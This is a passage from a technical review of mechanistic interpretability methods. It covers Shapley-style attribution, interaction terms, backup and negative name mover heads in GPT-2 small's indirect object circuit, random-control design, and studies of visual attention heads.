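The result also depends on whether the players are single heads or groups. Suppose that a behaviour worth 30 points survives as long as either head x or a chain of three other heads is intact. With the four heads as players, x gets 22.5 points and the chain gets 7.5, or 2.5 per head. With x and the whole chain as two players, each gets 15. The chain gets less in the first calculation because losing any one of its three heads breaks it, so it is more likely to fail before x does.

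The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, takes a grouping into account while still giving every member a share. *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value* describes it as two steps. The first treats the groups as players and calculates a Shapley value for each. The second divides each group's value among its members, again by the Shapley rule. In the example, the chain gets 15 points and each of its heads gets 5. For overlapping classes of heads, a researcher could treat the three regions as groups, which would keep their shares at 5, 14 and 10 and divide each share among the region's heads.

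The Owen value requires every player to belong to exactly one group, so it cannot use the overlapping classes themselves as groups. Assigning the shared members to a single class meets this requirement, but the ranking of A and B then depends on which class gets them, even though the model and its losses stay the same. If the shared members go to A, then A gets 15.5 points and B gets 13.5. If they go to B, then A gets 4.5 and B gets 24.5.

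*Configuration values* (Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo, 2006) extended the Owen value to groups that may share players, again by averaging over random orders. To apply this idea to the example, we can shuffle the two classes, then shuffle the regions within each class, and remove the shared members with whichever class comes first. Region a then gets 5 points, b gets 14.5 and s gets 9.5. Of the points for s, 4.5 come from orders in which A goes first and 5 from orders in which B does. Adding these to the points for each class's exclusive region gives 9.5 for A and 19.5 for B, the same as when the classes were the players.

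If the shared members instead go with whichever class comes last, the classes get 10.5 and 18.5, as they did when the researcher started with both ablated. Albizuri and colleagues likewise introduced a second value that they regard as the dual of the first. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration*, a later paper by Algaba, Rémila and Solal, also replaces the partition with groups that can overlap. These methods make the rules for shared players explicit, but a researcher still has to choose between them.

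### Interaction indices

A Shapley value combines what a component does alone with its share of every interaction. Harsanyi dividends separate the two. The dividend of a set is its joint loss minus the dividends of all smaller sets inside it. In the example, the dividends of a, b and s are their separate losses of 2, 10 and 8. The dividends of the pairs are their interactions, which are 6 for a and b, 2 for a and s, and 4 for b and s. The dividend of all three is their joint loss of 29 minus the separate losses, which total 20, and the pair interactions, which total 12. This gives −3.

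The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its set:

φ(a) = 2 + 6/2 + 2/2 − 3/3 = 5

Leaving out the larger sets saves computation but changes the total. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses only single heads and pairs. In the example, this shortcut gives shares of 6, 15 and 11, which add up to 32 points instead of 29. The paper also uses a different payoff, the entropy of the positions that heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama attend to most, so its shares describe how varied the heads' attention is, not what the model would lose without them.

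The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over all the settings in which it could occur. For a and b, the interaction is 6 when the shared members are intact and 3 when they are removed, so the index is 4.5. For a and s, the interaction is 2 when b is intact and −1 when b is removed, so the index is 0.5, which doesn't show the change of sign. Kaufman and colleagues used a similar measure to show that, in three of the four tasks, the worm's ASE and ASH neurons each contribute less when the other is intact.

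With hundreds of heads, calculating all the interactions is impossible, so newer methods search for the few that matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted a model of this kind to ablations of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the effects in the deepest layers than in the early ones. Leave-one-out values are least reliable where interactions are strong, so joint ablation is more important for a class of late heads than for a class of early ones.

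Some methods assume that interactions follow a simple pattern. *MinShap* (2026), a framework for redundancy, assumes that if restoring a circuit has no effect given the parts already active, it will still have no effect when more parts are active. According to the paper, redundancy, nonlinear interactions and changes in the network under ablation may break this assumption. A chain does break it, because restoring the first link has no effect until the second is active.

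### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values divide interactions equally by convention. When a and b together cause 6 points more damage than the sum of their separate losses, each gets 3 points under the axioms, and no experiment could show that 4 and 2 would be wrong. Defenders can reply that the convention is at least explicit, and that anyone who wants a single number per component must adopt some convention. But the choice of players can matter more than the axioms, as the example of head x and the chain shows. Reporting the dividends next to the shares lets readers see how much of each share comes from equal division.

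A more empirical worry is that the average includes states that never occur in normal use. In a random order of 1,024 heads, half the contributions are measured with at least 512 heads already removed, when the model may produce nonsense. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge that zero ablation adds to the problem, because the zeros are themselves unusual inputs to the rest of the model.

Truncation and mean ablation reduce the problem. Ghorbani and Zou also trained one classifier with random filters switched off so that it would adapt to missing filters. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, presumably because the filters had become more redundant, so this remedy changed the model being studied. For overlapping classes, a simpler solution is to use regions as the players. If two classes of twenty heads share three, this game never ablates more than 37 heads and leaves the rest of the model intact.

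Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. A head that adds 10 points on half the prompts and subtracts 10 on the other half gets a share of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. A class can likewise get a total of zero because its members oppose each other. When the prompts are of different kinds, a researcher can address this by calculating shares for each kind separately, since the additivity axiom makes the shares on a mixture of prompts averages of the shares on each kind. Held and Yang found a head this way with a positive share for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

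Finally, a component's share does not predict the effect of removing it. If two components together account for 30 points, each has a share of 15 whether either one is enough on its own or both are needed. Removing one loses no points in the first case and all 30 in the second. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Under this theorem, a method whose shares are additive and sum to the total can, in some cases, do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would respond to a local change. The Shapley value meets both conditions.

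The usual reply is to treat Shapley values as a ranking and test it by ablation, as Ghorbani and Zou did, and as Held and Yang did. Arora and colleagues go further and train the ranking directly, so that for any number k, keeping only the top k components preserves as much of the behaviour as possible. On a public benchmark for locating circuits, their method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. But such a ranking can undervalue one of two classes that back each other up. Once one is on the list, adding the other preserves no more of the behaviour, so the second may rank no higher than components that play no role.

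## Backup, dependence and opposition between classes in the indirect object circuit

Two classes can distort each other's ablation effects even if they share no heads. One may take over when the other is ablated, rely on the other's output, or work against it. All three relations occur in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Their main measure was the logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of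 prompts.

### Seven classes of heads

The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
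| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when those are ablated |

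Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method changes a head's output along one route while holding the other heads fixed. When the route runs straight to the logits, it measures the head's direct effect.

In repeated text, induction heads help the model copy a token, but in this circuit their output carries the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the figure was under 8%. One therefore cannot tell from a high induction score what a head contributes to this task.

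Wang and colleagues also isolated the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, and then ablated whole classes within it. They took the averages from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The isolated circuit's logit difference was about 3.1, and it fell to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous token heads. These four losses add up to about three times the circuit's logit difference, so the classes cannot be contributing separately.

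No head belongs to two classes, partly because of how the classes were defined. Some S-inhibition heads also directly favoured the right name once the name movers were removed, but Wang and colleagues left them in their existing class and applied the backup label only to heads that had no other label.

### How the backup heads came to light

To check whether they had missed any copies of the three name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. They then repeated path patching in the ablated model. Heads that had slightly favoured the right name now had the largest direct effects. The negative name movers opposed the right name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now favoured it.

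The backup class consists of the eight heads that belong to no other class and had a direct effect above 2% after this ablation. Wang and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary. In the intact model, the eight heads behave differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy them. Head 11.2 mainly copies the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject and writes against it.

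### Self-repair

The response to losing the name movers is an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model by ablating whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation removed. Part of this came from a later attention layer that raised the answer's logit more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token and did so less after the ablation.

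Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, randomly switching off units during training, might explain the backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it could still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined the amount of repair as

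self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablation raised the correct token's logit.

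Some self-repair involves no backup component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too and the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term restores 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough guide. The effect is smaller for the logit difference, because normalisation scales both names' logits together. A ratio of 1.02 would add 0.07 to a difference of 3.56.

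Repair can also come from reduced opposition. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of such neurons account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, and that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

Because of self-repair, ablating a class measures only what the model cannot replace, which may be much less than the class normally contributes. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is a smaller problem for finding a circuit's members than for measuring their importance, because the most important heads usually still have visible effects, though the name movers are an exception.

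### Natural indirect effects and interaction terms

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured every head in GPT-2 small in two ways. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with a corrupted prompt that had the same template but three unrelated names. Let Y be the logit difference between the clean prompt's two names. The definitions, which come from causal mediation analysis, are

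natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(clean) − Y(clean, but with the head's corrupted output)

pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(corrupted, but with the head's clean output) − Y(corrupted)

interaction term (INT) = NIE − PIE

The natural indirect effect is the effect of ablating one head with a resampled output. The pure indirect effect is the head's contribution when the rest of the model is processing the corrupted prompt. The table gives the results for the three name movers and S-inhibition head 8.6.

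| Head | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 (name mover) | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises performance by almost nine times as much as ablating it in a clean run lowers it. For name mover 9.6, the two measures have opposite signs because ablating it alone improves performance. This head ranks second among the 144 heads by PIE but 142nd by NIE, so a search that keeps the heads with the largest ablation effects would discard it.

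Ranking by PIE leads to different mistakes. Head 8.6 has the largest NIE of any head, but its PIE is close to zero. Its signal makes the name movers attend less to "John", but a corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers cannot copy either name. For similar reasons, only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads ranks in the top 26 by PIE, while all nine do by NIE.

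Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction term comes from non-linearity in the later layers:

INT = δ(head)ᵀ H δ(rest)

Here δ(head) is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ(rest) is the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by other routes, and H contains the second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the range of these changes. If the later layers responded linearly, H would be zero and NIE and PIE would agree. They also agree more when the two prompts are similar. Across all heads, their rank correlation was 0.509 when the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, but 0.919 when they swapped the original two names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names.

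The same paper's main theorem concerns joint ablation. For any set of heads C,

v(C) = sum of the NIEs of the heads in C + sum of xINT(T) over all subsets T of C with at least two heads

For a pair of heads, the cross-interaction xINT is the interaction between them, and for larger subsets it is the Harsanyi dividend. The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions.

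The signs of INT and xINT are easy to confuse. For a head that helps the model, a negative INT means that the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model has lost the relevant information. A positive xINT between two helpful heads means that each has a larger effect when the other is gone.

Cross-interactions can be large. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, which gives a cross-interaction of about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of this problem when they ablated the same heads in the full model and in the isolated circuit. The results were similar for random sets and whole classes, but differed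 by up to 3.09 for sets that a search had chosen to maximise the gap.

### S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them

In the original account, the S-inhibition heads rely on the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. If so, ablating an S-inhibition head should reduce the effect of ablating one of the heads it relies on, and vice versa. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in all 36 pairs, with cross-interactions between −0.004 and −0.503. The strongest was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating 8.6 lowers performance by 1.214 when 5.5 is intact and by 0.711 when 5.5 is also ablated.

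This remaining effect does not contradict the original account, because 8.6 also receives information from other heads, and 5.5 also feeds other S-inhibition heads. A better test adds up each early head's cross-interactions with all four S-inhibition heads. For 5.5 they total −1.013, while its ablation effect is 1.082. For eight of the nine early heads, the total is between 81% and 117% of the head's ablation effect. If interactions among three or more heads are small, these eight heads would have little effect left once all four S-inhibition heads were ablated. For 5.8, the total is about twice the ablation effect, so either interactions among three or more heads must matter there or the head must also do something else.

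Wang and colleagues provide evidence for duplicate detection without using ablation. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, compared with only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead.

### Backup heads with and without the name movers

*Mechanistic Tomography* tested backup between three whole groups of heads: the three name movers (which the paper calls "primary" name movers), the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The study ran 21 selected ablations on 128 pairs of names in eight prompt forms (four wordings, each with both orders of the names). It ran everything once with mean ablation and once with zero ablation.

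On one template, mean-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and mean-ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum. Over all eight prompt forms, the interaction between the two groups was about 1.08 with mean ablation and 1.27 with zero ablation. The backups as a group therefore compensate for the name movers.

The results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues show which members are responsible. The table gives the effect of ablating each backup head with the name movers intact and with them ablated. The last two columns come from the paper's tables, so they may differ slightly from the rounded figures in its text.

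| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Cross-interaction with name movers | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.024 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.274 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.028 | 0.364 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.260 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.596 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so similar behaviour does not reliably predict which heads will substitute for each other. The effect of head 11.2 changes most. It copies the subject and harms performance in the intact model, but helps when the name movers are absent.

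The eight cross-interactions add up to 1.06, close to the group interaction of 1.08 in *Mechanistic Tomography*. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two studies used different prompts and ablations, and the sum ignores interactions among the backups. But if the sum is roughly right, heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about 80% of the backup effect.

The interaction term (INT) would not have identified these two heads. It is strongly negative for 10.10 (−0.368), which seems to suggest backup, but is −0.074 for 10.2 and almost zero for 11.2. INT compares a head with the rest of the model as a whole, so it does not show which class, if any, can replace the head.

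### Opposition from the negative name movers

The negative name movers lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested this by replacing the input these heads receive from the name movers with an activation from a prompt with unrelated names. The heads' preference for attending to the indirect object over the subject almost disappeared, leaving a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

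The harm done by the negative name movers should therefore depend on the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers to "Mary". Vaidvanathan and colleagues confirmed this. Ablating 10.7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is also ablated. For 11.10, the gain falls from 0.83 to 0.41. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction.

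The positive interaction here reflects dependence, although a positive interaction normally suggests backup. Dependence between helpful heads, as in a chain, gives a negative interaction. When a harmful head depends on another head, ablating the other head moves the harmful head's negative effect towards zero, so the interaction is positive. The sign of an interaction is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports whether each class helps or harms.

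The group ablations in *Mechanistic Tomography* show how much this opposition hides. The table gives the average loss in logit difference over the eight prompt forms, so negative numbers are improvements. The figure for zero-ablating the name movers alone can be calculated from the other three in its column.

| Ablated | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.304 | −0.115 |
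| Negative name movers | −2.270 | −2.335 |
| Both | −0.136 | −0.769 |
| Interaction | 1.830 | 1.681 |

Mean-ablating the name movers lowers performance by 0.30 when the negative name movers are intact, and by 2.13, about seven times as much, when the negative name movers are already ablated. Ablating only the name movers hides most of their contribution because it also removes most of the opposition to them. With zero ablation, the name movers even appear slightly harmful when ablated alone.

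Name movers interacted more strongly with negative name movers than with backups in every prompt form, under both kinds of ablation. The average gap was 0.750 with mean ablation (95% interval 0.562 to 0.934) and 0.413 with zero ablation (0.207 to 0.611). The resampled ablations of Vaidvanathan and colleagues are consistent with this. When the name movers were ablated, the effect of ablating head 10.7 changed from −1.25 to +0.27, a cross-interaction of about 1.5, which exceeds the total for all eight backup heads. Reduced opposition therefore seems to do more than backup to keep the effect of ablating the name movers small.

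*Mechanistic Tomography* also divides each interaction by the number of possible head pairs. Under mean ablation, the interaction per pair is 6.8 times as large with the negative name movers as with the backups. The division exaggerates this contrast if only a few backups respond, because the inactive ones still count in the denominator. Comparing whole groups is more informative.

### Predicting partial ablations

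The group results come from removing entire classes. *Mechanistic Tomography* also tested whether the same interactions help predict the effect of removing only some members of each class. It mean-ablated 240 combinations of heads on 256 pairs of names, using one template. The combinations varied in the number of heads from each class, and often included at least two name movers so that any backup could appear.

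The simplest model gave each group its own curve for the loss as more of its heads are removed, and added the three curves together. The study then added a product term for one pair of groups at a time:

predicted loss = f(name movers removed) + g(backups removed) + h(negative name movers removed) + c × q₁ × q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the proportions of the two groups that the ablation removes. It fitted the models on four fifths of the combinations and tested them on the rest, rotating through all five parts.

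| Model | Mean absolute error | R² on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group effects only | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Adding name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Adding name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Adding backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Adding all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The term for name movers and negative name movers reduced the error by about a third, while the term for name movers and backups reduced it by 2%. Backup may still matter, because according to the paper it is strongest when both groups are removed, and few of the tested combinations come close to that. The model also treats all eight backups as interchangeable. If heads 10.2 and 11.2 provide most of the backup, the number of backups removed is a poor measure of how much backup is left.

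The experiment with whole classes found an effect that required all three and that pairwise interactions did not explain. This effect was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation, so a model with only pairwise interactions would mispredict the result of ablating all three classes together.

### How ablation type and metric affect the class roles

The three studies differed in the values they used to replace head outputs. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with unrelated names, *Mechanistic Tomography* used zeros or averages over clean prompts, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the output from a single corrupted prompt. For name movers, both kinds of average obscure the particular name. The output from a corrupted prompt instead promotes an unrelated name, which could affect later heads in a way that an average would not. The choice matters more for the duplicate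 token heads, because every clean prompt repeats a name, and an average over clean prompts preserves the information that a name is repeated.

These differences don't seem to explain the main results. The interaction with the negative name movers is the largest under both zero and mean ablation, and the single-head results with resampling agree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also compared mean and resample ablation in another GPT-2 circuit, for judging whether one year is later than another. The cross-interactions of all six pairs of early MLP layers had the same sign under both methods.

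One discrepancy remains. Under resample ablation, head 10.7 helps the model once the name movers are removed. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, however, mean-ablating both negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) after the name movers are removed still raises the logit difference by 0.44. Both results could be right if 11.10 remains harmful, but the discrepancy could also come from the different replacement values.

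The disagreement about backups more likely comes from a difference in metric. Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and chose heads whose direct effect then exceeded a threshold, whether or not that effect had grown, so a head with a small, steady contribution could qualify. Direct effects also leave out the response of later heads. If head 10.1 or 10.10 writes more strongly for "Mary" when the name movers are ablated, later components may offset the increase, leaving the head's total ablation effect unchanged. Measuring each head's direct and total effects before and after ablating the name movers would distinguish these explanations.

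The evidence supports the roles assigned to the early heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, although the name movers contribute much more than ablating their class alone suggests. The backup class needs to be divided, because the evidence for backup is strong for heads 10.2 and 11.2, weaker for 10.6 and 11.9, and slight or absent for the other four. The term "backup" describes only what these heads do in this task, since Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names on more general text without any ablation.

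The negative name movers oppose the right answer only to the extent that other heads have promoted it. Whether this is harmful depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident. The logit difference, measured on prompts that the model nearly always gets right, cannot show that benefit.

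## Random controls and metrics that test whether a class matters

Ablating almost any group of heads does some damage, so the effect of ablating a class means little until researchers compare it with the effect of ablating other heads. A 10-point loss is striking if ablating other sets of the same size causes no loss, but not if it causes a 9-point loss. The result also depends on the metric, which may not detect the damage at all.

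### Building a matched random control

A class is usually compared with sets of heads drawn at random. Each random set should have as many heads in each layer as the class does, because larger sets tend to do more damage and heads at different depths affect the output by different amounts. The sets should exclude members of the class, since including them would make the class look less unusual than it is. For example, if a class has twelve heads in layer 14 and eight in layer 15, and each layer has 32, a matched random control consists of twelve of the other 20 heads in layer 14 and eight of the other 24 in layer 15.

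In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) adds an upper limit by ablating every head in the relevant layers. In one experiment, a 51-million-parameter model had to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Ablating four heads in its first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while ablating four others from the same layer had no effect.

A single random set can mislead. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) steered the attention of language models that take audio towards one of six speakers in a recording. The accuracies from five layer-matched random sets spanned 64 percentage points on one model and 2.5 on another.

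It is therefore better to draw many sets and rank the class among them. If b of R random sets have an effect at least as large as the class's, the rank p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The p-value is the probability that the class would rank this high if it were just another random draw. With 20 random sets, p cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to stay below 0.05 after correcting for tests of several classes. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest of twelve p-values by twelve. A researcher testing twelve classes therefore needs at least 239 random sets per class for any corrected p-value to reach 0.05.

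The heads should also be chosen and tested on separate data. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, but noise gives the measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five heads with the largest measured effects will average about 0.2 nats on the prompts used to choose them, but their expected average on new prompts is zero.

Ablating a class can have a larger effect than ablating well-built random control sets solely because of the members it shares with another class. Ablating only its exclusive members tests for this, but requires new control sets matched to the smaller size. Those sets should exclude members of the other class, which could increase the control's effect.

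### A misplaced hook in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied most of these steps to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang wrote 200 such prompts, used half to choose heads and kept the other half for testing.

The study began with a programming error that Huang found in existing code. The code was meant to zero one head at a time using a hook, a function that changes a model's activations while it runs, but the hook acted on the output of the whole attention layer. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads into one list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies the list by an output matrix. Each block of 64 numbers belongs to one head before this multiplication, but afterwards every number is a mixture of all twelve. Zeroing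 64 numbers at that point therefore removes a little of every head's contribution without fully removing any head's.

Huang measured the effect of all 144 heads with the misplaced hook and with a correct one. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap. The error is easy to miss because the faulty method still produces a ranking that looks plausible. To catch it, Huang uses automatic tests that check that the hook changes only the chosen head's values and that removing it restores the original output.

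### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but none of the 200 simple additions that Huang used as a control task. Because accuracy on the additions was already zero, no ablation could lower it. On the copying task, accuracy was near its maximum, and it would not fall if an ablation made the model less confident but left the right word as its top choice.

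Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both situations. On the copying task, the model was almost always right, but the log-probability averaged only −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%.

The five heads chosen using the first half of the prompts had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the second half, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 layer-matched sets, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so both p-values are 1/1,001.

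This result is less informative than its p-values make it seem. The figure of 0.412 is the mean of five separate ablations, so it does not measure the effect of removing all five heads together. Huang also chose the heads for their large ablation effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (correlation 0.974), so the top five were nearly certain to beat random sets. The test does confirm that the effects are repeatable. It would be harder to pass for a class defined by an attention pattern, because the members of such a class may not have large effects.

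It is also unclear whether the five heads have much to do with copying. Four are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads of the indirect object circuit, which are in layers 5 and 6. To test whether the heads' effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies a loss of about 0.27 nats on addition, a task the model cannot do. The difference for random sets averaged 0.011 nats, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run the heads again had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274.

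In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so specificity may vary between models. Specificity is also hard to define here, because a loss of 0.1 nats may not mean the same thing on a task with an average log-probability of −0.83 as on one with an average of −7.44.

### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

Researchers who study vision-language models now disagree about random controls. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 attention heads by how strongly it attended from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question, and called the top 100 gaze heads.

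To test the heads, Gandikota and Bau steered them towards one panel by adding a very large number to their attention scores for that panel and subtracting it from their scores for the other five. Another language model then judged which panel the answer described. Its judgement matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 14.6% when they steered 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35. Guessing would give 16.7%.

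Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, started from a different task, in which a model draws a box around an object described in the prompt. They scored heads by how strongly the generated tokens attend to the correct region, and called the top heads visual retrieval heads. Masking the top 20, so that they could not contribute, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points across eleven models. Masking 20 random heads had little effect.

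Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that each claim rests on a single random draw. The two papers also used different interventions, tasks and metrics, so their results are not comparable. Kadir and Sonntag therefore broke the two scores down into three choices and tried every combination on Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The question either names a position ("the third panel from the left") or refers to an object ("Find the truck").
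- The score uses attention from the last prompt token, from the tokens of the question or from the generated answer.
- The pictures are comic panels or photographs.

This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve classes of 100 heads. The table shows how many heads two classes share when they differ in one choice.

| What differs | Median number of shared heads (range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96 to 99 |
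| Pictures | 84 (78 to 91) |
| Type of question | 55 (35 to 79) |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 (36 to 79) |

Two random sets would share about nine heads, so all twelve classes are related. But scoring attention from different tokens typically replaces half the heads in a class. The scores for gaze heads and visual retrieval heads differ in both the question and the tokens, and in this model Kadir and Sonntag found that the top 20 heads for each score had only two in common.

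### Necessity and steering in the twelve classes

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model needs each class by blocking that class's heads from attending to the image. The model had to choose which of four objects a photograph showed. The necessity score is the drop that blocking causes in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop when the photograph shows something unrelated.

A stricter version arranges four photographs in a grid. The score compares the effect of hiding the cell that contains the answer with that of hiding another cell of the same size, so general damage from the masking cancels out. The highest possible score is 0.716.

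In the steering test, the model again saw four photographs. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads are steered to the correct cell, minus its probability when they are steered to a wrong cell. Kadir and Sonntag read these probabilities directly from the model, so they did not need a judge. The table gives each score first for classes found with comics, then for classes found with photographs.

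| Tokens and question | Necessity | Necessity in the grid | Steering | Steering, mean of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, position | −0.009, −0.002 | 0.004, 0.001 | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 |
| Last token, object | 0.002, −0.002 | 0.005, 0.007 | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 |
| Question tokens, position | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.194, 0.222 | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 |
| Question tokens, object | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.381, 0.333 | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 |
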